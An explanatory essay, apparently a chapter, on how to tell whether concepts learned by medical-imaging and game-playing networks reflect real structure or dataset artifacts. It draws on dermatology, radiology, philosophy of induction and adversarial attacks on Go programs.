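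Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, calls a similar problem in forensic science the "criminalist's paradox". Suppose an examiner can't decide whether a smudged fingerprint matches a suspect's, then hears that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Taking the confession into account makes the examiner more likely to be right. But the jury will hear both the confession and the match, treat them as independent, and so count the confession twice. If knowing about the confession raises the examiner's rate of false matches from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and nothing else changes, a reported match loses 90% of its value as evidence.

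Thompson's solution depends on the examiner's role. A physician who makes the final diagnosis should consider everything, but a specialist who reads one test for that physician should report only what the test shows. By this standard, the dermatologist may use the ink if she makes the final diagnosis, but not if a colleague has asked her for an independent second opinion.

Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, use the paradox to challenge the principle that people should base their judgements on all the evidence they have. Gebharter (2026) grants that both sides of the forensic debate have a point, since outside information can make an analysis more reliable but less useful to whoever has to decide. The conflict is easier to manage if the dermatologist records her opinion of the lesion before she sees the ink,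 because the person who decides can then weigh her opinion and the ink separately.

Readers do follow earlier opinions in practice. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and disagreements go to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Copying therefore kept some doubtful cases from arbitration. However, the study was not randomised, and it found no clear difference in how many cancers the programme detected.

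*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial with specialists who diagnose skin samples. The medical news outlet Physician's Weekly reports that 149 of them provided 5,322 interpretations. Earlier diagnoses shifted the specialists' own diagnoses towards greater or lesser severity, and sometimes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The results were similar for specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so telling a dermatologist to disregard the ink would probably not be enough.

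## What it means for a concept to track real structure

Violet ink is a real mark, and where doctors use it selectively, it is a real sign that one of them was worried. Calling the pattern "not real" is therefore too vague an objection to the ink rule, or to any machine concept that people suspect of being an artifact.

Researchers rarely spell the objection out. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers about "spurious" correlations, the usual term for the links that shortcuts exploit. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal definition. The more common objections were that a correlation fails on new data (44%), has nothing to do with the task (36%), may cause harm (28%) or isn't what a person would use (18%). Bell and Wang point out that all four could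 apply to the metal markers in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, but only some of them apply when the cue is sun-damaged skin.

### A background cue that students learned

An actinic keratosis is a patch of abnormal skin caused by long exposure to sunlight that can develop into cancer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Earlier work had shown that networks outperformed experts partly because people often misdiagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, so the researchers looked for what the network was using to identify them.

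Tschandl and colleagues made a heat map for every training image and used hand-drawn outlines to separate the lesion from the skin around it. They then divided the map's average strength in the background by its average strength in the lesion. This ratio averaged 0.48 for keratoses and 0.32 for the other diagnoses, so the background mattered less than the lesion but more for keratoses than for the rest. They concluded that the network was responding to sun damage in the surrounding skin, and they suspect that doctors miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a post about the study, attributes this narrow focus to a human habit of seeing only what a quick decision requires.

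To find out whether people could use the sun-damaged skin around keratoses as a clue, researchers invited 650 fourth-year medical students who had not yet learned to detect skin cancer. 200 agreed to take part, and 189 answered more than half of the questions. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, and then diagnosed 25 images, 6 of which showed keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for the clue, and the students took the same test again.

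The students diagnosed 47.3% of the keratoses correctly, up from 32.5%, and their score on all 25 images rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, or about one more correct answer per student. The keratoses account for roughly 3.6 of those 3.9 percentage points, so scores on the other 19 images hardly changed. Practice alone should have raised those scores too, and merely answering "keratosis" more often should have lowered them. However, both effects could have occurred and cancelled out, and there was no untaught group to rule this out. The experiment also does not meet the background section's definition of a teachability test, because the students saw the same images twice.

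The answer key was more independent than the one in the chess study. The test came from a benchmark of 1,511 images. Pathologists had diagnosed about half of them, and most of the other diagnoses came from long-term follow-up or agreement among experts.

### Why sun damage is a medical sign

Sun-damaged skin is in the background of the picture, like the snow in the photographs of wolves. Tschandl and colleagues argue that attention to the background can still be part of a valid concept, because chronic sun damage causes keratoses. It is always present in the skin around them, but may not be present around other lesions.

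Research on the biology supports this. According to *The Promise of Semantic Segmentation in Detecting Actinic Keratosis Using Clinical Photography*, the damaged skin around actinic keratoses contains expanding groups of cells with genetic changes that favour cancer, which makes new lesions more likely. *AΚtransU-Net*, a paper on detecting keratoses, reports that they often occur alongside changes in the surrounding skin that aren't yet visible. The keratosis and the damage around it thus result from the same process in the patient's body, which happens whether or not anyone takes a photograph.

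Part of the link between sun-damaged skin and keratoses in this collection could still be an artifact. A practice in Queensland supplied 267 of the benchmark's images, and its patients typically have chronic sun damage. If it also supplied a disproportionate share of the keratoses, damaged skin would predict keratosis partly by identifying the clinic, as a hospital tag does. Comparing keratoses with other lesions within the Queensland images would show how much of the link remains.

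A heat map shows only which parts of an image affected a network's output, so this network might also have responded to something else in the background, such as the way one clinic lit its photographs. The students' lesson would still be correct, because the lecturer taught them to look for sun damage, which dermatologists already understood. An expert who learns an unnamed concept from examples has no such existing knowledge to rely on, and could learn to recognize the lighting instead.

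### A link that stays the same everywhere

Perhaps sun damage differs from ink because its link to the diagnosis holds everywhere. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. Suppose that researchers have data from several settings e, such as different hospitals. They want to predict a target Y from a set S of measured properties, written X with the subscript S. The prediction is invariant if

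P(Y | X_S) is the same in every setting e

Peters and colleagues prove, for a standard class of causal models, that the direct causes of Y have this property, as long as the change of setting doesn't act on Y directly. To look for these causes, their method tests every set of properties for invariance and keeps only the properties shared by all the passing sets. Researchers don't need to know how the settings differ.

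In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to networks, which have to learn useful properties from pixels. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The digit's shape indicated the correct label 75% of the time. Its colour indicated the correct label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained to prefer properties whose link to the label was the same in both training sets scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set.

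This account handles hospital tags well, because the link between a tag and pneumonia depends on which hospitals a collection includes. But it can accept a bad cue if the settings are too similar. Chest drains are a realistic example, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat a pneumothorax. Peters and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the settings are identical, many different sets of properties can pass. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a further problem by constructing a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all of the training data, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on sufficiently different data.

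The account can also rule out a good cue. A sign of disease is usually an effect of the disease, not a cause, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such links may change between settings, giving the example of predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it. If half of a clinic's patients have the disease, 80% of those with the sign are ill. If only 10% have it, the figure is 31%. Under the formula above, the sign would count as unstable, although only the share of patients with the disease has changed.

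A better version for medicine would compare likelihood ratios, which don't depend on how common the disease is, though even these can vary between clinics for a legitimate sign. Suppose all keratoses have sun-damaged skin around them, but so do 25% of other lesions at one clinic and 80% at another, where the patients have spent more time outdoors. The likelihood ratio of damaged skin is 4 at the first clinic and 1.25 at the second, where the sign is nearly useless for identifying a keratosis. Undamaged skin still rules out a keratosis at both clinics, so that part of the lesson holds.

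### A causal path from the disease to the image

The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of intervention. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. By this standard, a cue tracks a disease if giving someone the disease, or curing it, would change the cue.

Doctors can't infect patients to test whether a cue tracks pneumonia, but they can compare scans taken before and after the pneumonia is cured. On this account, a hospital tag doesn't track pneumonia, because moving a patient to another hospital changes the tag without affecting the disease, and curing the patient doesn't change the tag.

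To show that a concept tracks real structure in a disease, an intervention has to act on the patient, not just on the model's input. When researchers add ink to a mole and a network's score rises, they learn what causes the score, but nothing about the causes or effects of melanoma. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explaining AI models, Freiesleben and König (2023) warn against treating explanations as if they had no particular purpose. Auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon it models are separate goals, and they may need different techniques.

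Ink marks are a problem for the causal account because they meet its criterion. A melanoma changes the look of a mole, which worries a doctor, who then marks it. Without the melanoma, there would probably have been no ink. Similarly, a pneumothorax leads medical staff to insert a chest drain. To exclude these cues, the account has to rule out causal paths that run through the decisions of medical staff.

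Sun damage creates the opposite difficulty. If a doctor freezes off a keratosis, the skin around it remains damaged, because sunlight caused both the keratosis and the damage. Bell and Wang describe a similar case, in which the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting up the sky would not move the sea, so the correlation between brightness and tides is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is still dependable enough to help predict the tides. A causal account must therefore allow for common causes if it is to include sun damage.

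### Which patterns to extend to new cases

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people are entitled to extend some patterns to new cases but not others. Every emerald examined so far has been green. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has therefore also been grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue after t. Goodman used "projectible" for terms that people are entitled to extend to new cases, such as "green" but not "grue."

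We can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applies this puzzle to neural networks. He recounts Goodman's conclusion that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify conclusions.

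The photographs in an archive support the claim that inked moles are often melanomas, but they equally support the narrower claim that this is true at the clinics that supplied the photographs. Held-out cases come from the same clinics, so they can't show whether the broader claim is true. Judging the broader claim requires knowing why the clinics use ink.

Entrenchment is a poor substitute for that knowledge because it counts against every new machine concept, including any that would advance medicine. It could also come to favour an artifact. If a generation of dermatologists learned the ink rule, the rule would become entrenched but would still fail on unmarked skin.

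The American philosopher W. V. Quine offered a better reason to trust familiar categories. Evolution shaped human perception to notice features that helped our ancestors survive, so those features are probably reliable. But as Buckner points out, Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace this inherited sense of similarity. Some features are real even though people can't perceive them. For example, many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cells where most humans have three, and they can see contrasts in each other's plumage that we can't.

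### Artifacts that become useful once people understand them

Buckner is concerned with features that networks can use but people can't see. He discusses an experiment on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them although people notice nothing wrong. Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network only on such images, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The second network could reliably classify unaltered images, so the invisible alterations must have carried information about the true categories. A critic objected that this information had leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the information could only have passed through the invisible features.

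Buckner argues that such features may be artefacts, a third category alongside noise and real patterns in the world. He defines artefacts as systematic patterns that arise when instruments interact with the world. This category is broader than dataset artifacts and includes effects of how a network processes an image. The Doppler effect is an example of an artefact. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

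Buckner's second example, the Gibbs phenomenon, shows that an artefact can help with one task and mislead in another. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the result overshoots near the jump. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but it exaggerates how high the signal goes. In a recording of the heart, he suggests, it might help to separate the phases of a heartbeat but cause serious mistakes in setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

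Ink fits this account well, since a clinic that knows why the ink is there can weigh it as a colleague's opinion. But knowing where a cue comes from doesn't always make it useful. Everyone knows where a hospital tag comes from, yet the tag can't help a doctor at that hospital decide which patients have pneumonia.

Buckner also suggests looking for the same feature with many different machine learning methods, since a feature they all find is less likely to be an artefact. This should help identify patterns that come from one network's design. It would not expose ink as an artefact, because every method would find the ink in the same photographs.

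Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, distinguishes features that people don't use from features that are peculiar to one dataset, since the two are easy to confuse. In his example, a network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shape that defines a sweater, or likely clues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could use a texture typical of sweaters, which is a good clue that people ignore. It could also use a colour or background that happens to go with sweaters in that dataset, and only this last kind of feature is spurious.

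Before the lecture, sun damage was a good clue that the medical students weren't using, like the texture of the sweater. A faint scanner trace would be just as unfamiliar to them, but it is accidental, like the background. An expert's surprise at a machine concept is therefore not evidence that the concept is an artifact. Freiesleben speculates that there are far more useful predictive concepts that people don't use than ones they do. If so, people may have a lot to learn from networks.

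### Real for what purpose

Chest drains don't fit neatly into Freiesleben's scheme. They indicate a pneumothorax in hospitals around the world, so they aren't specific to one dataset, and radiologists know what they are. Whether they are a good cue depends on what someone wants to know.

A hospital could reasonably count the patients it treated for a pneumothorax last year by searching its X-rays for drains. An emergency doctor looking for an untreated pneumothorax can't use drains at all. Drains are equally real in both tasks, but they are evidence of treatment, which is relevant only to the hospital's count.

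The look that a portable scanner gives an X-ray suggests that the patient was too ill to move, so it may help predict who will die in hospital. It is little help in telling whether a bedridden patient has pneumonia, since the other bedridden patients on the ward have portable X-rays too.

People choose the purpose a cue should serve, but whether it serves that purpose is a matter of fact. For example, drains can't be used to detect untreated disease, whatever people expect. Bell and Wang therefore go too far when they conclude from their review that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder".

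This table applies the four accounts to the hard cases, taking the purpose to be diagnosis:

| Cue | Is the link constant? | Does the disease cause the cue? | Where does the pattern extend? | What does the cue show, given its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | No, it depends on marking habits | Yes, through a doctor's suspicion | To clinics that mark moles in the same way | A doctor was worried |
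| Chest drain | Largely, wherever drains are the usual treatment | Yes, through diagnosis and treatment | To patients already treated | The patient had treatment |
| Portable scanner | No, it depends on who gets a bedside X-ray | Partly, because severe illness keeps patients in bed | To hospitals with similar routines | The patient was probably too ill to move |
| Hospital tag | No, it depends on which hospitals are compared | No | Only to the same mix of hospitals | Where the patient was |
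| Sun-damaged skin | In direction, but not in strength | No, sunlight causes both | To most patients, but less usefully where nearly everyone has sun damage | The skin has had long exposure to a cause of the disease |

Sun damage would remain if people collected the images differently, which separates it from the other cues, although no single column does. The ink would vanish if doctors stopped marking moles, and the drain would vanish if they took the X-ray before treatment. Staff could change the scanner or the tag by moving the patient.

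A cue can be part of the patient's body and still be an artifact of data collection, which includes choosing the patients. If an archive took its sick patients from a general hospital and its healthy ones from a children's hospital, body size would predict the disease regardless of the camera. The link would disappear once both groups included people of the same ages.

From here on, a concept tracks real structure if its link to the condition survives changes in how the data were collected. Examples are changes in which patients are included, what staff do to them before taking the image, which equipment staff use and who supplies the labels. The condition must be the one the user needs to detect, such as an untreated pneumothorax. The link may vary in strength among the patients the concept is meant for, and it may come from a common cause. The concept doesn't need a name, and people needn't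 have used it before.

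## Does a passed test show that the concept is real?

Suppose that radiologists learn a machine concept from a network that reads chest scans, and then get more held-out scans right than before. Anyone who concludes that the concept tracks real structure needs four premises:

1. The taught experts score higher on held-out cases.
2. The concept caused the rise, and practice did not.
3. The concept could raise the score only by carrying information about the answer key.
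4. It carries that information for a reason that holds beyond this collection.

A passed test directly shows only that scores rose. A comparison group and a careful choice of score can also establish that the concept caused the rise and that it carries information. If that information also holds up elsewhere, and the answer key correctly records the disease, it follows that the concept is real. But the test doesn't show that the information will hold up elsewhere, and this is the only one of these conditions that an artifact has to violate.

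### What a comparison group can establish

The higher score is the easiest premise to check, but the test cases must be new. If an archive holds two photographs of the same mole and a random split puts one in the lesson and the other in the test, a trainee may simply remember the answer. Splitting the archive by patient prevents this.

Showing that the concept caused the rise requires comparison groups. Suppose three groups of radiologists all start at 70%. One group learns the machine concept and reaches 78%. Another reads the same scans without a lesson and reaches 73%. The third gets an equally long lesson on a made-up concept and reaches 75%. Practice then accounts for 3 of the 8 points, the extra attention that any lesson encourages accounts for another 2, and the concept accounts for the remaining 3. The chess study had neither kind of comparison group, so the grandmasters' gain could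 include the effects of practice and extra attention.

However, an artifact would also pass this comparison. In the invented collection of inked moles, trainees who learn that ink suggests melanoma will outscore trainees who learn a made-up rule, because ink predicts the labels there. The comparison shows that the content of the lesson mattered, but not whether that content was about the disease or the clinic.

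### How accuracy can rise without new information

A lesson about a meaningless pattern can improve an expert's score by changing how often she gives each answer. For example, a dermatologist with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% is tested on 100 melanomas and 900 harmless moles. She gets 80 melanomas and 720 moles right, for an accuracy of 80%. If the lesson leads her to change half of her "melanoma" answers to "harmless", in effect at random, she gets 40 fewer melanomas and 90 more moles right. Her accuracy rises to 85%, although she now misses 60 of the 100 melanomas.

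Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would expose this. Sensitivity falls by 40 points and specificity rises by 10, so their average falls from 80% to 65%. (For yes-or-no answers, this average equals the AUC.)

With a score that doesn't reward such shifts, the premise about information has a simple justification. Let K be the answer key, E everything the expert can already see and use, and C the concept. If C adds no information, then

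P(K | E, C) = P(K | E)

and no way of combining C with E can beat the best way of using E alone. Experts may not be using E in the best way, so a lesson could still help by making them more careful, but a lesson on a made-up concept should do that as well. If the taught group beats the group with the made-up lesson on a suitable score, the concept very probably carries information about the key that the experts weren't using.

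### Two archives with the same test results

In two hypothetical archives of chest scans, a pale band appears on 70% of diseased patients' scans and 5% of healthy patients' scans. In the first archive, the disease thickens a membrane, which shows up as the band. In the second, the band comes from a different scanner setting that technicians use when a doctor already suspects the disease.

If the band overlaps with what radiologists already look for to the same extent in both archives, radiologists who learn it will improve equally in both. A larger test, a comparison group or an answer key based on biopsies would not distinguish the archives, because the held-out scans show how often the band and the disease occur together, but not why.

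If the technicians used one setting for everybody, the band would still be linked to the disease in the first archive but would no longer be linked to it in the second. A teachability test doesn't change how the scans are collected, so it gives no evidence about what would happen.

### What a pass does to the odds

A pass can still change the probability that a concept is real if real concepts and artifacts pass at different rates. Nobody has measured these rates, so the following figures are only illustrative.

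Suppose that researchers test 200 machine concepts. Half of them track real structure, and the other half are obvious artifacts, such as tags and pen marks. The real concepts pass 60% of the time and the artifacts 80% of the time. Then 60 real concepts and 80 artifacts pass, so a concept that passes has only a 43% chance of being real, down from 50% before the test. In terms of odds,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | real) / P(pass | artifact) = 1 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

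Artifacts could plausibly pass more often than real signs of disease. A pen mark is easy to learn, and it can give experts information that their own reading of the lesion lacks. A real sign may be subtle, or it may largely duplicate what experts already look for, so learning it would hardly raise their scores.

With other rates, a pass would favour a real concept:

| Real concepts that pass | Artifacts that pass | Chance that a concept is real after a pass, starting from 50% |
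|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 60% | 3% | 95% |
| 100% | 80% | 56% |

A pass is evidence that a concept is real if real concepts pass more often than artifacts do. They easily could if most artifacts were hard to see. Suppose real concepts pass 60% of the time, obvious artifacts 80% and faint ones 10%. A pass then raises the probability that a concept is real as long as fewer than about 71% of artifacts are obvious.

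The last row shows that if obvious artifacts pass 80% of the time, a pass can't raise the probability that a concept is real above 56%, even if every real concept passes. A pass is strong evidence only if artifacts nearly always fail the test.

Repeating the test with a new group of radiologists on the same archive doesn't help much, because an artifact that raised one group's scores will probably raise the next group's too. The results aren't independent, so multiplying the odds again for each new group would be a mistake.

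Evidence from outside the test can matter far more. Suppose biologists already understand why a sign should accompany a disease, as they do with sun-damaged skin and actinic keratoses, and this makes the sign 90% likely to be real. With the original pass rates, a pass would lower that probability only to 87%, which would still be high because of the biology.

### Would experts notice an artifact?

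Many people would object that experts are less gullible than these figures imply. The strength of this objection depends on how often experts notice an artifact. A radiologist who realised that a lesson was about a hospital tag would presumably reject it. If experts rejected half of the obvious artifacts, only 40 of the 100 would pass, and a pass would raise the chance that a concept is real to 60%. If they rejected 90%, the chance would rise to 88%.

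Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can recognise a model that relies on an artifact. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category only. To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to clean images from other categories and counted the network as defective if more than 85% of its answers moved to the altered category.

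They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible artifacts, and the others didn't. The participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. These are the median ratings:

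| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who were both warned and shown concept scores clearly rejected the defective models. These scores measure how much a network's answer depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so somebody has to suspect the tag before the method can reveal it. Judging by the ratings, heat maps seem to have made people a little more doubtful. But Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted the artifact even for sound models that weren't using it.

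Recognizing dog breeds requires no medical training, so the dog-breed study can't show whether doctors would do better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. After two cases without help, each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps.

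The biased models relied on cues that had little to do with the diagnosis. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of them predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps drew attention to irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Here is how accuracy changed from the clinicians' unaided level of 73.0%:

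| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, and this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team thought the misdirected heat maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. The clinicians mostly lost specificity, meaning they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

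The participants may have been unprepared for the problem. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. They also weren't radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better. However, heat maps don't seem to help other specialists much either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

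The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were following a model's advice on each case, and nobody was trying to teach them its cues. Experts in a teachability test would be worse off in one respect. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, so feedback on their answers might have warned them. But an artifact that predicts the labels makes experts more accurate on cases from the archive, so feedback on those cases would encourage them to keep using it.

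### What experts notice when they look for cues

Experts can do much better when noticing cues is their task. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to help audit five skin cancer classifiers, including two that consumers could use on their phones. A generative program made two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers trained the program to change only features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

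The dermatologists worked independently and didn't know which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they could see. They examined thousands of images.

Dermatologists use many of these differences themselves. The most common difference for every classifier was a darker lesion, and others included an irregular pigment network and the number of colours in a lesion. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in hair, skin grooves and a pink tint across the whole picture. For one classifier, they noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs of magnified images.

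DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 skin images and ran the classifiers on them again, which confirmed that the tint affected the predictions. A pinker tint moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant. Lighting and camera settings can produce this kind of tint, so it is very probably an artifact.

The audit shows that doctors can detect artifacts, but they had a great deal of help. They could compare two versions of the same lesion, and they had no reason to assume the differences were medically meaningful. An expert in a teachability test sees different patients, and a teacher has just presented the concept as worth learning.

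Experts can also spot a cue without knowing whether it is medically relevant. The dermatologists noticed that some classifiers used brown spots on the skin around a lesion. These spots may reflect age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but they aren't part of established guidelines for diagnosing it. Hair, another cue, might indicate which part of the body a photograph shows. DeGrave and colleagues therefore describe the relevance of several of these cues as debatable. They also warn that human biases may have kept the dermatologists from seeing patterns specific to AI.

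Still, teaching a concept gives people a chance to question it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. People who examined the model found that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Presumably, somebody already thought the patient was dying. Anyone who works on the ward could explain this as soon as they heard the cue, and could add that the cue would become less reliable if visiting habits changed.

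While a concept stays inside a network, people who know the ward can't raise this kind of objection. Teaching the concept to experts makes the objection possible, especially if the teacher can put the concept into words. Experts who learn from examples alone may describe the wrong feature or none at all. The chance to object is a real benefit of teaching, but a higher test score doesn't show that anyone took it.

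### Does human perception filter out artifacts?

Another reply is that people can't learn most of what misleads a network, such as faint scanner noise or traces spread over a whole image. Testing whether experts can learn a concept would therefore rule out most artifacts.

A teachability test filters out artifacts that people can't see, but it leaves the visible ones. People learned to predict the output of a classifier that sorted huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a ruler or a violet pen mark is no harder to see than snow. Visible artifacts can also do a lot of damage, as the experiment with scale bars showed.

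Some artifacts that affect a whole image are also visible. The dermatologists noticed a pink tint, for example, although comparing two versions of the same photograph probably made the tint easier to see.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 artifacts are obvious and pass 80% of the time, while the other 50 are faint and pass 10% of the time. Then 40 obvious artifacts and 5 faint ones pass, along with 60 of the 100 real concepts. A pass now raises the chance that a concept is real from 50% to 57%, so the filter helps a little. But 40 of the 45 artifacts that pass are obvious. After a pass, a researcher can worry less about faint artifacts such as scanner noise, and should worry more about obvious ones such as tags, pen marks and signs of treatment.

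Perception also filters out real signs that are too faint to see. If people could not see half of the real concepts and half of the artifacts, this filter would not change the odds that a concept is real. It raises those odds only if real concepts are easier to see than artifacts, and there is no general reason to expect that. Early signs of a disease can be faint, whereas clinics choose pen marks and rulers because people can see them.

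### Chess has no cameras or hospitals

The best-known teachability test seems to avoid these problems. It used AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, so its training positions had no labels from technicians or marks drawn by clinics.

That is true, and it makes AlphaZero's concepts more credible than those of a network trained on hospital archives. But Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters against AlphaZero's own moves, so the grandmasters would have scored higher by copying any mistake that AlphaZero makes consistently. Research on Go, another board game that AlphaZero mastered, shows that programs far stronger than people can make such mistakes.

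In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

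The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo searched about 10 million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in other superhuman programs, although their attacker beat those much less often without further training. They also describe another team's attacker, which beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games when the replica used a moderate amount of search. They estimate that the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional at that setting.

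KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers, one of which won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo had a large search budget. They also tried nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 81% of its games against it at a lower search setting.

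One suspected cause was the type of network, since all these programs used one that processes an image or a board in small local regions. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program using a different type, a transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to an attacker that used another version of the ring. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a poor way of judging whether groups are safe, because its opponent has the same weakness and never exploits it.

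Self-play is also a way of collecting data. Its positions come from games between players with the same habits, so a rule that works in those games can fail against an opponent with different habits. KataGo's tendency to treat large rings of stones as safe fits the definition of a shortcut quite well.

Suppose researchers had extracted this trust from KataGo and taught it to professionals. If they had used KataGo's own judgements as the answer key, the professionals' scores would have risen as they learned to make KataGo's mistake. Testing them on held-out positions from KataGo's games against itself would not have revealed the mistake.

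Something close to a teachability test has been done in Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team that discovered the weakness, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The measure of success was independent, since the rules of Go decide who wins. Yet the attack worked because of how its opponents had learned to play, and a program that relied on it lost to amateurs. A person can therefore learn a machine concept and improve greatly by an objective measure, even though the concept works only against a particular group of opponents.

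Go programs other than KataGo also have blind spots. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often misplayed ladders, a pattern that people teach to novices.

None of this shows that the concepts in the chess study were wrong. The attackers steered KataGo into unusual positions, and in ordinary ones its judgement is far better than any person's. AlphaZero's strength at chess is a good reason to expect most of its ideas to be sound. If someone starts out 95% sure a concept is sound, even the unfavourable pass rates from the first example would lower their confidence only to 93%. But that confidence would come from AlphaZero's record of winning games, and the grandmasters' scores would add little to it.

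### Is teachability at least necessary?

Even the weaker claim that a real concept must be teachable is doubtful, so researchers cannot safely discard every concept that fails the test. In the first example, 40 of the 100 real concepts failed, along with 20 of the 100 artifacts, so a failure raised the chance that a concept was real from 50% to 67%. These figures are invented too, but there are good reasons to think that real concepts can fail.

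People can fail to learn a cue that predicts the answer perfectly, as they did with the position of a single coloured patch. If a disease had a sign like this, most people would fail a test on it.

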